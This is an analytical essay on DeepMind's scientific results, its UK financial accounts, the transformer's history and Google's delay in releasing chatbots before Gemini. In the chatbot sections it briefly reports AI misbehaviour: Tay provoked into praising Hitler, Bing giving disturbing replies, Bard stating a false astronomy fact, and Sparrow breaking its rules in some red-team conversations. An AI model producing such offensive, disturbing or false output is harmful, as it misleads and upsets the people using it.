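GNoME predicts which combinations of elements could form stable crystals. New crystals could lead to better batteries, solar cells or superconductors. The program proposes structures, estimates their energy with a neural network and checks the promising ones with a slower physics calculation. It then learns from the results. Amil Merchant and colleagues announced 2.2 million new structures in *Nature* in November 2023, about 380,000 of which they considered the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the structures independently.

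Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined a sample of the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained rare radioactive elements, so they are unlikely to have any practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which chemists usually reserve for substances with some demonstrated use.

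GNoME also gives each atom a fixed place in the crystal, but in many real crystals two elements share the same places more or less at random. It can therefore count several ordered arrangements as new discoveries when all of them would be the same known, disordered compound in a laboratory.

The same problem affected a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, which chose some of its targets using DeepMind's data. In 2023 its researchers reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, mainly because it had misidentified known ones. Their criticism applies more to the laboratory than to GNoME, but it removed what had looked like quick experimental support for GNoME's predictions.

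DeepMind stood by its paper, and GNoME may still save chemists time by narrowing their search. New materials also typically take a decade or more to reach a product, and only three years have passed. Even so, the headline number counts the candidates a computer can list, which gives very little indication of how many anyone will want to make.

### Weather forecasts

Conventional weather models solve the equations of physics for the whole atmosphere, which requires a supercomputer. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from about four decades of past weather. It predicts conditions six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to calculate the next six hours, and repeats this until the forecast covers ten days. Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) reported that GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one TPU and was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on 90 percent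 of 1,380 measures.

Public weather agencies adopted the approach quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs the physics-based model, built its own AI model with a similar design and put it into regular operation in February 2025. In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, introduced a model it had developed from GraphCast. The new model needed 0.3 percent of the computing power of the agency's conventional model to produce a forecast, but its first version was worse at predicting hurricane strength. The European model predicted the paths of hurricanes in 2025 very well but also had essentially no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

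DeepMind built a separate model for hurricanes with advice from the US National Hurricane Center. The Center scores every forecast after the season, which makes its evaluation more independent than most evidence about DeepMind's work. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, compared DeepMind's model with other models and with the Center's official forecasts:

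- In the Atlantic, it predicted storms' paths slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead.
- In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecasts of storms' paths from two to five days ahead.
- For the strength of storms, it was the best model in the Atlantic and about as good as the official forecasts at most times. In the eastern Pacific, it led the other individual models for the first two days, but specialised hurricane models then overtook it.

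The comparison left out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because DeepMind's model was not yet available. Forecasters could also see the model's predictions when they wrote the official forecasts, so the accuracy of those forecasts partly reflected the model's skill.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that the official forecast was the most skilful and consistent overall, better than any individual model. But in his own agency's report, DeepMind's model beat the official forecast at several time ranges. Hogsett still had good reasons for caution, because the National Hurricane Center had only one season of experience with the model and forecasters often couldn't tell why it had made a particular prediction. He also pointed out that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors,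 so forecasters learn more from having both.

The model did well again in 2026. In September, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that it was predicting storms' paths more accurately than all other public models and the official forecasts. In October, conventional models initially showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would hit the Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The model's scores over two seasons are much harder to attribute to luck than its forecast for one storm.

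Better forecasts of a cyclone's path give people more time to leave. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that the model can give an extra day of warning. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources WeatherNext AI Cyclone Forecasting Model* (2026) explains that this means the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier two-day ones. DeepMind released the model for free in August 2026. Google has used a related model for weather forecasts in Search, Gemini and Pixel phones since late 2025.

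### Why an important result can earn its owner little

AlphaFold and the hurricane model are probably the most useful of these results to the public, but neither brings Alphabet much money directly. Alphabet gives both away, and many users are universities and public agencies that also give their own results away. People who evacuate before a hurricane, for example, benefit greatly from the forecast without paying Google.

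Estimates of a result's value can also be misleading when they are based on what it would have cost to get the result by experiment. Solving AlphaFold's 200 million structures that way, at $100,000 each, would have cost $20 trillion. Nobody would have paid that, because most of the proteins are of little interest to anyone. The benefit comes from the much smaller number of predictions that change what a scientist does next.

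How much a discovery earns its owner depends on the share of the benefit the owner can keep. Suppose one discovery is worth $10 billion a year to the world and its owner keeps 1 percent, while another is worth $500 million a year and its owner keeps all of it. The second earns its owner five times as much. AlphaEvolve's savings in Google's data centres are like the second discovery, because Google owns the machines and benefits without having to sell anything. A small improvement to shared infrastructure can therefore be worth more to a large firm than a discovery that wins a Nobel Prize.

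Charging for AlphaFold 2 might not have earned much either. DeepMind trained it on protein structures that scientists had made public over several decades, and David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington released a similar program, RoseTTAFold, in the same week as AlphaFold 2. Many researchers would have switched to RoseTTAFold if DeepMind had charged. Free release may also have helped DeepMind recruit, but that benefit doesn't appear as revenue.

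Alphabet's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 did not stop others from learning from the published method. Within months of its publication, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a program with similar accuracy that drug companies can use for free. Isomorphic therefore has to stay ahead with unpublished improvements and turn them into drugs. Even with a good prediction program, that requires chemists, clinical trials and years of spending.

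## What do DeepMind's accounts show?

DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and made a profit of £44 million in 2020. It earns its money from other Alphabet companies, so its profit depends on how much Alphabet decides to pay it. City A.M.'s *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time* treated the change as the first sign that Google's purchase of the lab was "paying off", but the accounts provide very little evidence of what Alphabet gets in return for its spending. They are useful evidence of how much it spends on the lab.

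The accounts cover DeepMind Technologies Limited, which must file them every year with Companies House, the UK's company register. Its turnover (the British term for revenue) is intercompany revenue, meaning payments from other companies in its group under internal pricing rules, not income from customers. The table shows amounts in millions of pounds. Total costs include staff costs, and dashes mark missing figures.

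| Year | Turnover | Total costs | Staff and related costs | Profit or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54.4 | – | – | −302.2 |
| 2018 | 102.8 | – | 398 | −470.2 |
| 2019 | 265.5 | 717 | 473 | −476.6 |
| 2020 | 826.2 | 780 | – | 43.8 |
| 2021 | 1,364.7 | 1,253.5 | – | 102.4 |
| 2022 | 1,080.7 | 1,009.6 | 594.5 | 60.9 |
| 2023 | 1,526.9 | 1,390.6 | 826.2 | 112.9 |
| 2024 | 1,325.4 | 1,114.3 | 1,011.9 | 173.9 |

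DeepMind amended its 2021 accounts 16 days after first filing them, according to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. The table uses the 2021 figures that the company repeated a year later. The 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026, so the register may hold newer figures.

### The losses and the cancelled loan

In 2018 DeepMind lost more than Google had paid to buy it. Most of the money went on staff. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes On Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reported that these costs had nearly doubled in a year to £398 million, almost four times the lab's turnover.

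Alphabet covered the gap mainly by lending DeepMind money. At the end of 2018 the lab had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from Alphabet. The loan was less of a concern than a bank loan of that size would have been, because Alphabet owned the lab and had promised in writing to keep supporting it.

In 2019 Alphabet's Irish subsidiary waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind and the interest on it, according to Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020). DeepMind had already spent most of the loan, so the waiver did not give it another £1.1 billion to spend. Nor did the waiver reduce the reported loss for 2019. DeepMind's later balance sheets include a "capital contribution" of £1,114.8 million, which closely matches the loan, so the company seems to have recorded the cancelled debt as an investment by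 its owner rather than as income.

The waiver is weak evidence that the research had failed, because a parent company that lends to its own lab and later cancels the loan ends up in much the same position as one that paid for the research from the start. Alphabet had chosen to pay for years of research whose results it mostly could not sell, and the loan delayed when that choice appeared in the accounts.

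DeepMind's balance sheet also understates its past losses. The company lost £1,249 million between 2017 and 2019 and made £44 million in 2020, but its accumulated deficit at the start of 2021 was only £834 million. A reduction in share capital, which can cancel past losses on paper, may explain the difference. The filing history shows that the company issued new shares in October 2019 and that its directors filed a solvency statement four days later, which British companies use when they reduce their share capital. In November, a new company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, replaced Alphabet as the registered controlling owner.

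### How the lab became profitable

DeepMind's turnover rose by £561 million in 2020, while its costs rose by only £63 million. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported that DeepMind gave no specific reason for the increase in turnover, and mentioned a suggestion of "creative accounting". TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) also found the filing vague, and concluded that any profit tied the lab inextricably to Google's products and business model.

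In 2019, payments from other Alphabet companies covered 37 percent of DeepMind's costs, and loans covered much of the rest. In 2020 the payments exceeded its costs by about 6 percent, and they have exceeded its costs every year since. The change came just after Alphabet cancelled the loan and reorganised DeepMind's ownership. This pattern and its timing make a change in how Alphabet funded the lab a more likely explanation than a sudden increase in the use of its research.

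If Alphabet had paid costs plus 6 percent in 2019 as well, DeepMind would have reported turnover of about £760 million and an operating profit of more than £40 million, even with the same researchers, the same results and the same use of those results by Google.

"Creative accounting" is probably too harsh a description. Tax rules require companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, and adding a margin to costs is a common way to price contract research. The auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed the pricing policy and tested the calculations behind the charges for the 2024 accounts. Its approval is good evidence that the company followed accounting rules, but auditors don't judge whether the research was worth the price.

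TechTalks was right that DeepMind depended on Google, but this had also been true when the lab was making losses. When the directors approved the 2024 accounts, after five profitable years, Google LLC, Alphabet's main operating company, still promised to support DeepMind financially for another year. DeepMind has also paid money out to the group, including a £175 million dividend in 2023 to its holding company, which Alphabet also owns. Because Alphabet can move money into or out of the lab's company whenever it wants, the company's profit doesn't show whether the lab can support itself.

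### Why profit can rise when research is less useful

In its accounts for 2022, DeepMind explained that it calculated its fee by adding a margin to its expenses. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the margin is always 10 percent.

| Year | What happens | Costs | Payment from Alphabet | Profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google starts using one of the lab's results | £1,000 million | £1,100 million | £100 million |
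| 2 | The lab hires more people, but Google uses nothing new | £1,200 million | £1,320 million | £120 million |
| 3 | The lab spends less and finds a way to save Google £500 million a year | £800 million | £880 million | £80 million |

The lab's profit is lowest in the year it is most useful, and vice versa. The £500 million saving would appear as lower costs in whichever Alphabet company runs the data centres, and the lab would get no credit for it. The lab's profit also adds nothing to Alphabet's total profit, because the payment to the lab is an expense for another company in the group, and the two amounts cancel out when Alphabet combines its companies' accounts.

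The real figures also do not match what is known about Google's use of the research. DeepMind's turnover fell by 21 percent in 2022, the year YouTube began using MuZero to compress videos. The lab made large losses in 2017 and 2018, when WaveNet reached Google Assistant and Adaptive Battery reached Android phones.

However, the actual margin has varied. Turnover exceeded costs by about 9 percent in 2021, 7 percent in 2022, 10 percent in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024. In 2024 costs fell by a fifth while after-tax profit rose by more than half, which could not have happened with a fixed margin on all costs.

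Alphabet may have raised the margin, or it may add a margin to some costs and not others. A margin on staff costs alone doesn't fit either, because it would have risen from 12 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2024. DeepMind also claims a tax credit for research, which may have affected its profit. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) explains the fee more briefly than the previous year's report, and mentions a margin without tying it to expenses. Neither version links the fee to how much product groups use the research.

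### What is missing from the accounts

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the legal entity, covers less than the lab. It had two directors in 2024, and neither was Hassabis. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year, other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce and charge it for the cost. The directors also wrote that the 2023 merger with Google Brain "had no impact on the operations of the company". The merger changed who worked together and on what, but a reorganisation like that can leave the legal entity unchanged.

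The company owns almost none of the equipment that a modern AI lab needs. At the end of 2024 its equipment had a book value of £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, including heating, an average of about 0.8 megawatts. Training a frontier model, one that performs at or near the best level available at the time, can take tens of megawatts for months. The lab's main computing must therefore take place in data centres owned by other parts of Alphabet.

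DeepMind may still have paid for some of that computing through internal charges. Its non-staff costs fell from £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. The directors attributed the fall to lower charges from other Alphabet companies but did not explain what those charges had been for. If Alphabet stopped billing DeepMind for computing, the lab's reported costs would fall sharply even if it used more computing. This could also explain why turnover fell by 13 percent in 2024 while staff costs rose by 22 percent.

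Very little of the lab's spending goes directly to outsiders. In a report on how quickly it pays its suppliers, DeepMind (2026) said it had paid about £15 million in invoices in the first half of the year. Twice that amount would be less than 3 percent of its total costs in 2024. Nearly all the figures in its accounts therefore depend on how Alphabet divides costs among its companies. British rules let DeepMind keep the details of its transactions with them private because Alphabet owns all the companies involved.

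The accounts also leave out revenue from Gemini, because customers pay Google rather than DeepMind. DeepMind records research as an expense in the year it takes place, so discoveries such as AlphaFold don't appear as assets on the balance sheet. The company's only intangible asset is £1.2 million of goodwill, which usually comes from buying another business.

### What Alphabet's spending suggests

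The accounts show that Alphabet kept paying for the lab as it aged. The staff and related costs charged to DeepMind were about two and a half times as high in 2024 as in 2018. Alphabet's executives could have cut this spending, especially after cancelling a £1.1 billion loan, but they increased it, so they probably had not come to see the lab as a waste of money.

Rising staff costs are weaker evidence of practical relevance. They can mean more researchers or higher pay for the same ones, and competition for AI researchers was intense. ITPro reported that many of DeepMind's leading researchers earned £1 million or more a year. Alphabet may also have paid to keep researchers away from rivals or to preserve the chance of a future breakthrough.

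The spending also does not show that product groups wanted the research, because another Alphabet company may be DeepMind's legal customer even if no product manager decided that the work was worth buying.

DeepMind's accounts give a small hint of a change in priorities. The 2022 accounts describe the company as specialising in the "research and application of cutting edge machine learning", but from 2023 they give its speciality as "AI systems development". Its academic donations and sponsorships rose from £9.9 million in 2022 to £14.4 million in 2023, then fell to £3.9 million in 2024. These changes are consistent with the absorption hypothesis, but the new wording may reflect little more than a lawyer's preference, and another Alphabet company could have taken over the donations.

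### Which figures would answer the question?

To find out whether DeepMind is worth its cost to Alphabet, an analyst would need internal records that go well beyond the accounts:

- The full cost of the lab, including computing, wherever in Alphabet it appears. This should separate long-horizon research from work that product groups requested.
- The extra revenue or savings from each result that Google uses, less the cost of building it into a product. The record should include when Google stopped using a result as well as when it started.
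- What Google would have done without the lab. If a DeepMind system saves £50 million a year but commercial software would have saved £40 million at the same price, the lab has contributed only £10 million.
- How much product groups would spend on the lab's work if they could keep the money or buy from someone else.

Google probably has some of this information. For example, its engineers measured how much computing capacity AlphaEvolve recovered, and the company knows what that capacity costs. The last item may not exist even inside Alphabet, because its product groups don't pay for shared AI research.

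A breakdown of DeepMind's turnover by project would reveal little about which projects were successful, because under cost-based pricing a failed project that occupied 100 researchers for a year would bring in as much as a successful one of the same size. Even complete records of product use would miss whatever the lab adds to Alphabet's absorptive capacity, its ability to use outside research.

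## Why did Google's language research reach the public first through a rival?

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on a type of neural network that eight Google researchers described in 2017. By 2022 Google and DeepMind had several chatbots and large language models of their own, but the public could use almost none of them. The 2017 paper counts against the claim that corporate labs do irrelevant work, because few industrial research papers have changed more products. However, the labs' defenders have to explain why a much smaller company used the research to build the first mass-market chatbot.

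### What the transformer does

Most earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. As freeCodeCamp explains, they tended to lose information from the beginning of a long passage, and they were slow to train because each step needed the result of the one before.

The transformer processes all the words at once and calculates how much each one bears on the others. Take the sentence "The waiter returned the soup because it was cold." For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It then updates its representation of "it" in three steps:

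1. It multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each word, which gives every word a score.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. "Soup" might get 0.7 and "waiter" 0.1.
3. It adds the words' values together in proportion to their weights, so the new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the soup.

Researchers call this procedure attention. The network repeats it in many layers and learns from examples how to compute useful queries, keys and values. A passage of 1,000 words requires about a million comparisons per layer, but a chip can do many of them at once. This parallelism made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

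The eight researchers were trying to improve translation. Their larger model beat the best earlier English-to-German systems after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips.

Google soon used the transformer in its products. In October 2019 Search began using BERT, a transformer that Google researchers had published a year earlier, to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. A year later it used BERT for almost every search in English. By 2020 Google Translate had also replaced part of its older network with a transformer. BERT is good at interpreting sentences but was not built to write them, while OpenAI's GPT models can write at length by repeatedly predicting the next word. Google had first applied the transformer where it improved existing products, and those products had little need to generate long text.

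### Where the eight authors went

Seven of the eight authors had left Google by the time ChatGPT appeared. Illia Polosukhin left first and co-founded NEAR Protocol, a blockchain company. Aidan Gomez, who had been an intern, co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, and Jakob Uszkoreit co-founded the biotechnology company Inceptive. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar helped start Adept and then Essential AI. Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI. Llion Jones was the last to leave, according to Neuron Makers' *Part V · The Transformer*, and co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023.

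Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team. In June 2026 Shazeer left again, this time for OpenAI, and Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Vaswani (Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026)).

These departures helped Google's competitors, but they can't explain why OpenAI took the lead. OpenAI published GPT-3, the model that made its reputation, in May 2020. Only Polosukhin and Gomez had left Google by then, and neither had joined OpenAI. Kaiser did not join OpenAI until 2021. OpenAI needed only Google's published paper to build GPT-3, which makes the transformer an unusually large spillover.

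### The models Google and DeepMind had

| Model | Developer | First public description | Parameters | Public access before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | None |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | Paid access, by invitation from 2020 and more widely from 2021 |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | Up to 137 billion | Three restricted demos from August 2022 |
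| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | None |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | None |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | 70 billion | None |

Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

The chatbot Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. He and his colleagues trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations. Meena scored 79 percent on a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86 percent for people. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager for Meena, the team wanted to give outsiders limited access, but Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness (*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall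 Street Journal story carried by Fox Business). Google's staff could use it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that many of them enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic.

Shazeer joined the project, which gained more data and computing power and was renamed LaMDA. In May 2021 Pichai showed two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not allow a public demo. Pichai asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to start Character.AI.

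Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed the chatbot was sentient. Lemoine said the company changed its mind when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside Google. Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with LaMDA, so he is not a neutral witness. From August 2022, small groups of Americans could try LaMDA in an app that limited it to narrow tasks, such as talking about dogs.

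DeepMind's language models began as research on how such models improve with size. One of them, Gopher, was significantly more accurate than earlier large models on many tasks, especially questions about science and the humanities, but only about as accurate in logic and mathematics (Fortune, 2021). DeepMind published a survey of 21 risks from language models alongside its Gopher results and did not offer Gopher to customers.

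DeepMind's most useful result for other developers was Chinchilla, a language model that showed developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the text, which took about 6 × 10²³. It answered about 67 percent of a broad set of exam questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which matters a great deal for a product with millions of users. DeepMind published the finding, so competitors could apply it as easily as Google could.

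Sparrow was a version of Chinchilla built for conversation that could search the web for evidence. DeepMind trained it with people's ratings of its answers and a list of 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. Raters found its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by evidence 78 percent of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. DeepMind described Sparrow as a research model. In January 2023 Hassabis told Time that the lab was considering releasing a private test version later that year.

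DeepMind may have had a chatbot before Sparrow. Thibault Sottiaux, who worked there for six years, said in August 2026 that the lab had built a product like ChatGPT, called LMChat, a year before OpenAI's launch. He said Google shelved it because it might compete with Search, and that Google did not let DeepMind release anything that could disrupt its existing business (IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人* (2026)). LMChat plausibly existed, since DeepMind's paper on Gopher includes conversations with a version set up for chat. The reason he gave for shelving it is harder to check, and he now works for OpenAI.

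### Why did OpenAI build GPT-3 first?

Google's failure to release a chatbot in 2022 differs from its position in 2020, when it had not built a language model the size of GPT-3 and so had none to release.

In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, Godwin (2023), a former DeepMind researcher, blames the way the lab chose its projects. Godwin points out that Go and protein folding had clear targets, so everyone could tell when DeepMind had succeeded. GPT-3 had no such target. Nobody knew in advance how much training it would need before it became impressive, and tests of question answering didn't capture what it was like to use. The work was also mostly engineering, which academic reviewers often reject as lacking novelty. Because DeepMind measured itself by papers in leading journals, it had little reason to spend heavily on such a project.

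Promotion rules may have made this worse. An unnamed former DeepMind researcher, quoted in the newsletter essay *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*, said in early 2023 that staff needed to be the first or last author on papers to advance, so they preferred projects with two or three members. He said a project with 50 people was "unheard of" until shortly before he left. OpenAI, by contrast, gave its researchers and engineers the same job title and hired many good programmers who had never published an AI paper.

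However, the dates suggest that DeepMind was willing to build large language models but slow to start. According to its paper on Gopher, the lab trained the model in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but didn't announce it until a year later. DeepMind's interest in reinforcement learning also proved relevant, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from people's ratings, a method that researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had developed together in a 2017 paper. The lab's interest in games probably delayed its language work before 2020, but it doesn't explain why Gopher never became a product.

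Google Brain had a different problem, which was how it allocated computing power. Shazeer told Patel that each researcher there received one credit of computing power and could pool it with others' credits. This made it easy to drop a failing idea, but a very large model required many colleagues to give up their own experiments. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and then Google, has argued that OpenAI was willing to stake everything on one project while Google gave everyone a quota. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* in 2026, Dean said he would "somewhat agree" with this argument.

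Dean had once written a one-page memo calling it stupid to divide computing power and the best people among separate projects at Brain, the rest of Google Research and DeepMind. The division may have led Google Research to train PaLM, its largest language model, inefficiently. PaLM was published within a week of DeepMind's paper on Chinchilla. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind had found that training large models on proportionally much less data was inefficient.

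Fragmentation and caution about scale help to explain OpenAI's lead in 2020, but they explain much less about 2022. By early that year Google, despite its divisions, could train PaLM, a model three times the size of GPT-3, yet it kept its capable models inside the company. OpenAI's bet was also riskier than it looks now. Godwin notes that in 2019 it was far from clear that training on the whole internet would produce such abilities, and OpenAI could have lost a great deal of money and time.

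### ChatGPT, the "code red" and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and a million people signed up in five days. Within three weeks, Google's leaders had declared a "code red", and one executive told The New York Times that responding to such systems was make or break for the company (Hemmadi, 2022, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*). ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reports that Pichai brought in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings on AI. He also moved teams from other projects to AI products.

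On 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Bouchard recounts that Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent in a day after the mistake came to light. Bard opened to a waiting list in March, nearly four months after ChatGPT.

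Microsoft's preview contained factual errors too, and Bing gave some users such disturbing replies that Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Investors reacted more strongly to Google's error, probably because Google had more to lose. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, while Microsoft had only a small share of the search market.

### Fear of mistakes or fear for revenue?

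Participants disagree about why Google waited. Pichai said in April 2026 that the company chose to hold LaMDA back because it wasn't reliable enough (Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026)). Suleyman, who moved from DeepMind to Google and later joined Microsoft, recalls in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that half the company thought LaMDA was the future of search, while the other half thought it would never be safe, would always make things up and would "undermine our search business".

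Most of the evidence from before ChatGPT concerns the fear that a chatbot would make mistakes. Google's leaders turned down Meena over safety and fairness. Some employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into praising Hitler in 2016. Four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the Google research executive Zoubin Ghahramani said that releasing such technology widely would not be responsible, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). The same story reports that the novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant built by Google researchers and found it of little use. So Google also had reason to doubt that people wanted the product.

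The evidence about revenue mostly dates from later and comes from former employees, several of whom had joined competitors. But this difference in timing may be misleading, because executives can talk publicly about safety much more easily than about protecting advertising income.

Google's decisions are better evidence than the explanations people gave afterwards. It refused access even to outside researchers, who were no threat to search advertising, which suggests that the fear of embarrassment was real. But Google announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA can't have become much more reliable in that time, but ChatGPT had made it riskier for Google to wait.

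A calculation with partly invented numbers shows why the same risk could stop Google but not OpenAI. Suppose a chatbot would bring its owner $2 billion a year, but launching it gave Google a 10 percent chance of losing an eighth of its search revenue, either because the chatbot made public errors or because people stopped clicking on advertisements. Google earned about $160 billion from search in 2022, so the expected loss would be $2 billion a year, which would cancel the gain. OpenAI had no search engine, so it would face no such loss. Once a rival had launched a chatbot, much of the danger to search would exist whatever Google did, so holding back would no longer protect it.

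Dean's account suggests that Google underestimated the value of chatbots as well as overestimating their risk. He told Patel that Google looked at them "from a search perspective", where answers should ideally be right every time. It didn't fully appreciate how useful people would find them for jobs they would never give a search engine, such as summarising a text or drafting a letter to a vet. This admission is more convincing than Pichai's defence because it is less flattering to Google and Dean still worked there when he made it.

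### Labs, product groups or the firm

The researchers deserve the least blame for the missing product. De Freitas and Shazeer asked for access for outside researchers, a place in Assistant and a public demo, and resigned when they got no release. The labs can be faulted for dividing their resources and, in DeepMind's case, for starting late. Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which came in DeepMind's second decade, were much closer to a product than its earlier programs for board games. This is evidence against the decay hypothesis, under which the lab's academic habits would have kept making its work less useful as it aged.

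Google's product groups were good at using language research that improved their existing products. In 2007 its translation researchers had a system that won a government contest but needed 12 hours to translate a sentence. Dean spent two or three months with them and cut the time to about a tenth of a second. BERT reached Search within a year of its publication. A chatbot didn't fit any existing product, since it was worse than Search at what Search did, and no group was responsible for the other things it could do. To the extent that this was the problem, the research was sound but its transfer into products failed.

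The firm's incentives explain the most, because they account for both the long delay and its sudden end. Google's leaders had the final say over the labs and the product groups, and they changed course within weeks of a competitor's launch, with the same researchers and much the same models. On this explanation, a lab's practical relevance can stay low for years while its owner is comfortable, then rise when a rival threatens the owner. This is evidence against the idea that labs decay with age, and it fits a cycle driven by competition.

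The delay did not shut Google out of the market. Gemini, Bard's successor, has since attracted hundreds of millions of users, and Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025. But this recovery doesn't show what Google would have earned, or how large OpenAI would have become, if Google had launched first.

Google also became less willing to publish. In February 2023 Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work publicly, after years of running the department like a university (Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*). Companies in Arora and colleagues' study of patent citations tended to respond the same way when rivals used their science. Shazeer is less sure that publishing the transformer was a mistake. He told Patel that Google probably needed to see how big the opportunity was, which often becomes clear from what other companies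 do. If he is right, Google might not have built ChatGPT even if it had kept the transformer secret.

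## What changed once DeepMind was put in charge of Gemini?

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and assigned the new unit to build a general AI model for the whole company. That model, Gemini, now runs in most of Google's main products, so Google uses far more of the lab's work than before the merger. The lab has since lost some of its independence, and its models have trailed those of OpenAI or Anthropic for longer than they have led.

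### How the lab got a product

| Date | Change | Who gained authority |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | DeepMind and Google Brain merge | Hassabis, as chief executive of Google DeepMind |
| April 2024 | Google Research's remaining model-building teams join the unit | Hassabis |
| October 2024 | The Gemini app team joins from the division that runs Search | Hassabis |
| June 2025 | Koray Kavukcuoglu becomes Google's chief AI architect | Kavukcuoglu, who now also reports to Pichai |
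| August 2026 | Hassabis becomes chair, and some nontechnical teams move to corporate Google | Kavukcuoglu, who reports only to Pichai |

The merger put Hassabis in charge of most of the people at Google who could build a large language model, though the rest of Google Research stayed outside the new unit. It also reduced the division of computing power and people that Dean had criticised. Dean became chief scientist and led the technical work on Gemini with Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher. Google chose the name, Latin for "twins", partly because the model brought the two labs together.

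At first DeepMind built the model but did not run the chatbot that used it. Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, belonged to the division that ran Search. That month the app's image generator produced pictures of black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War, and Google stopped it from drawing people for six months. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Hassabis demanded and got more control after this failure.

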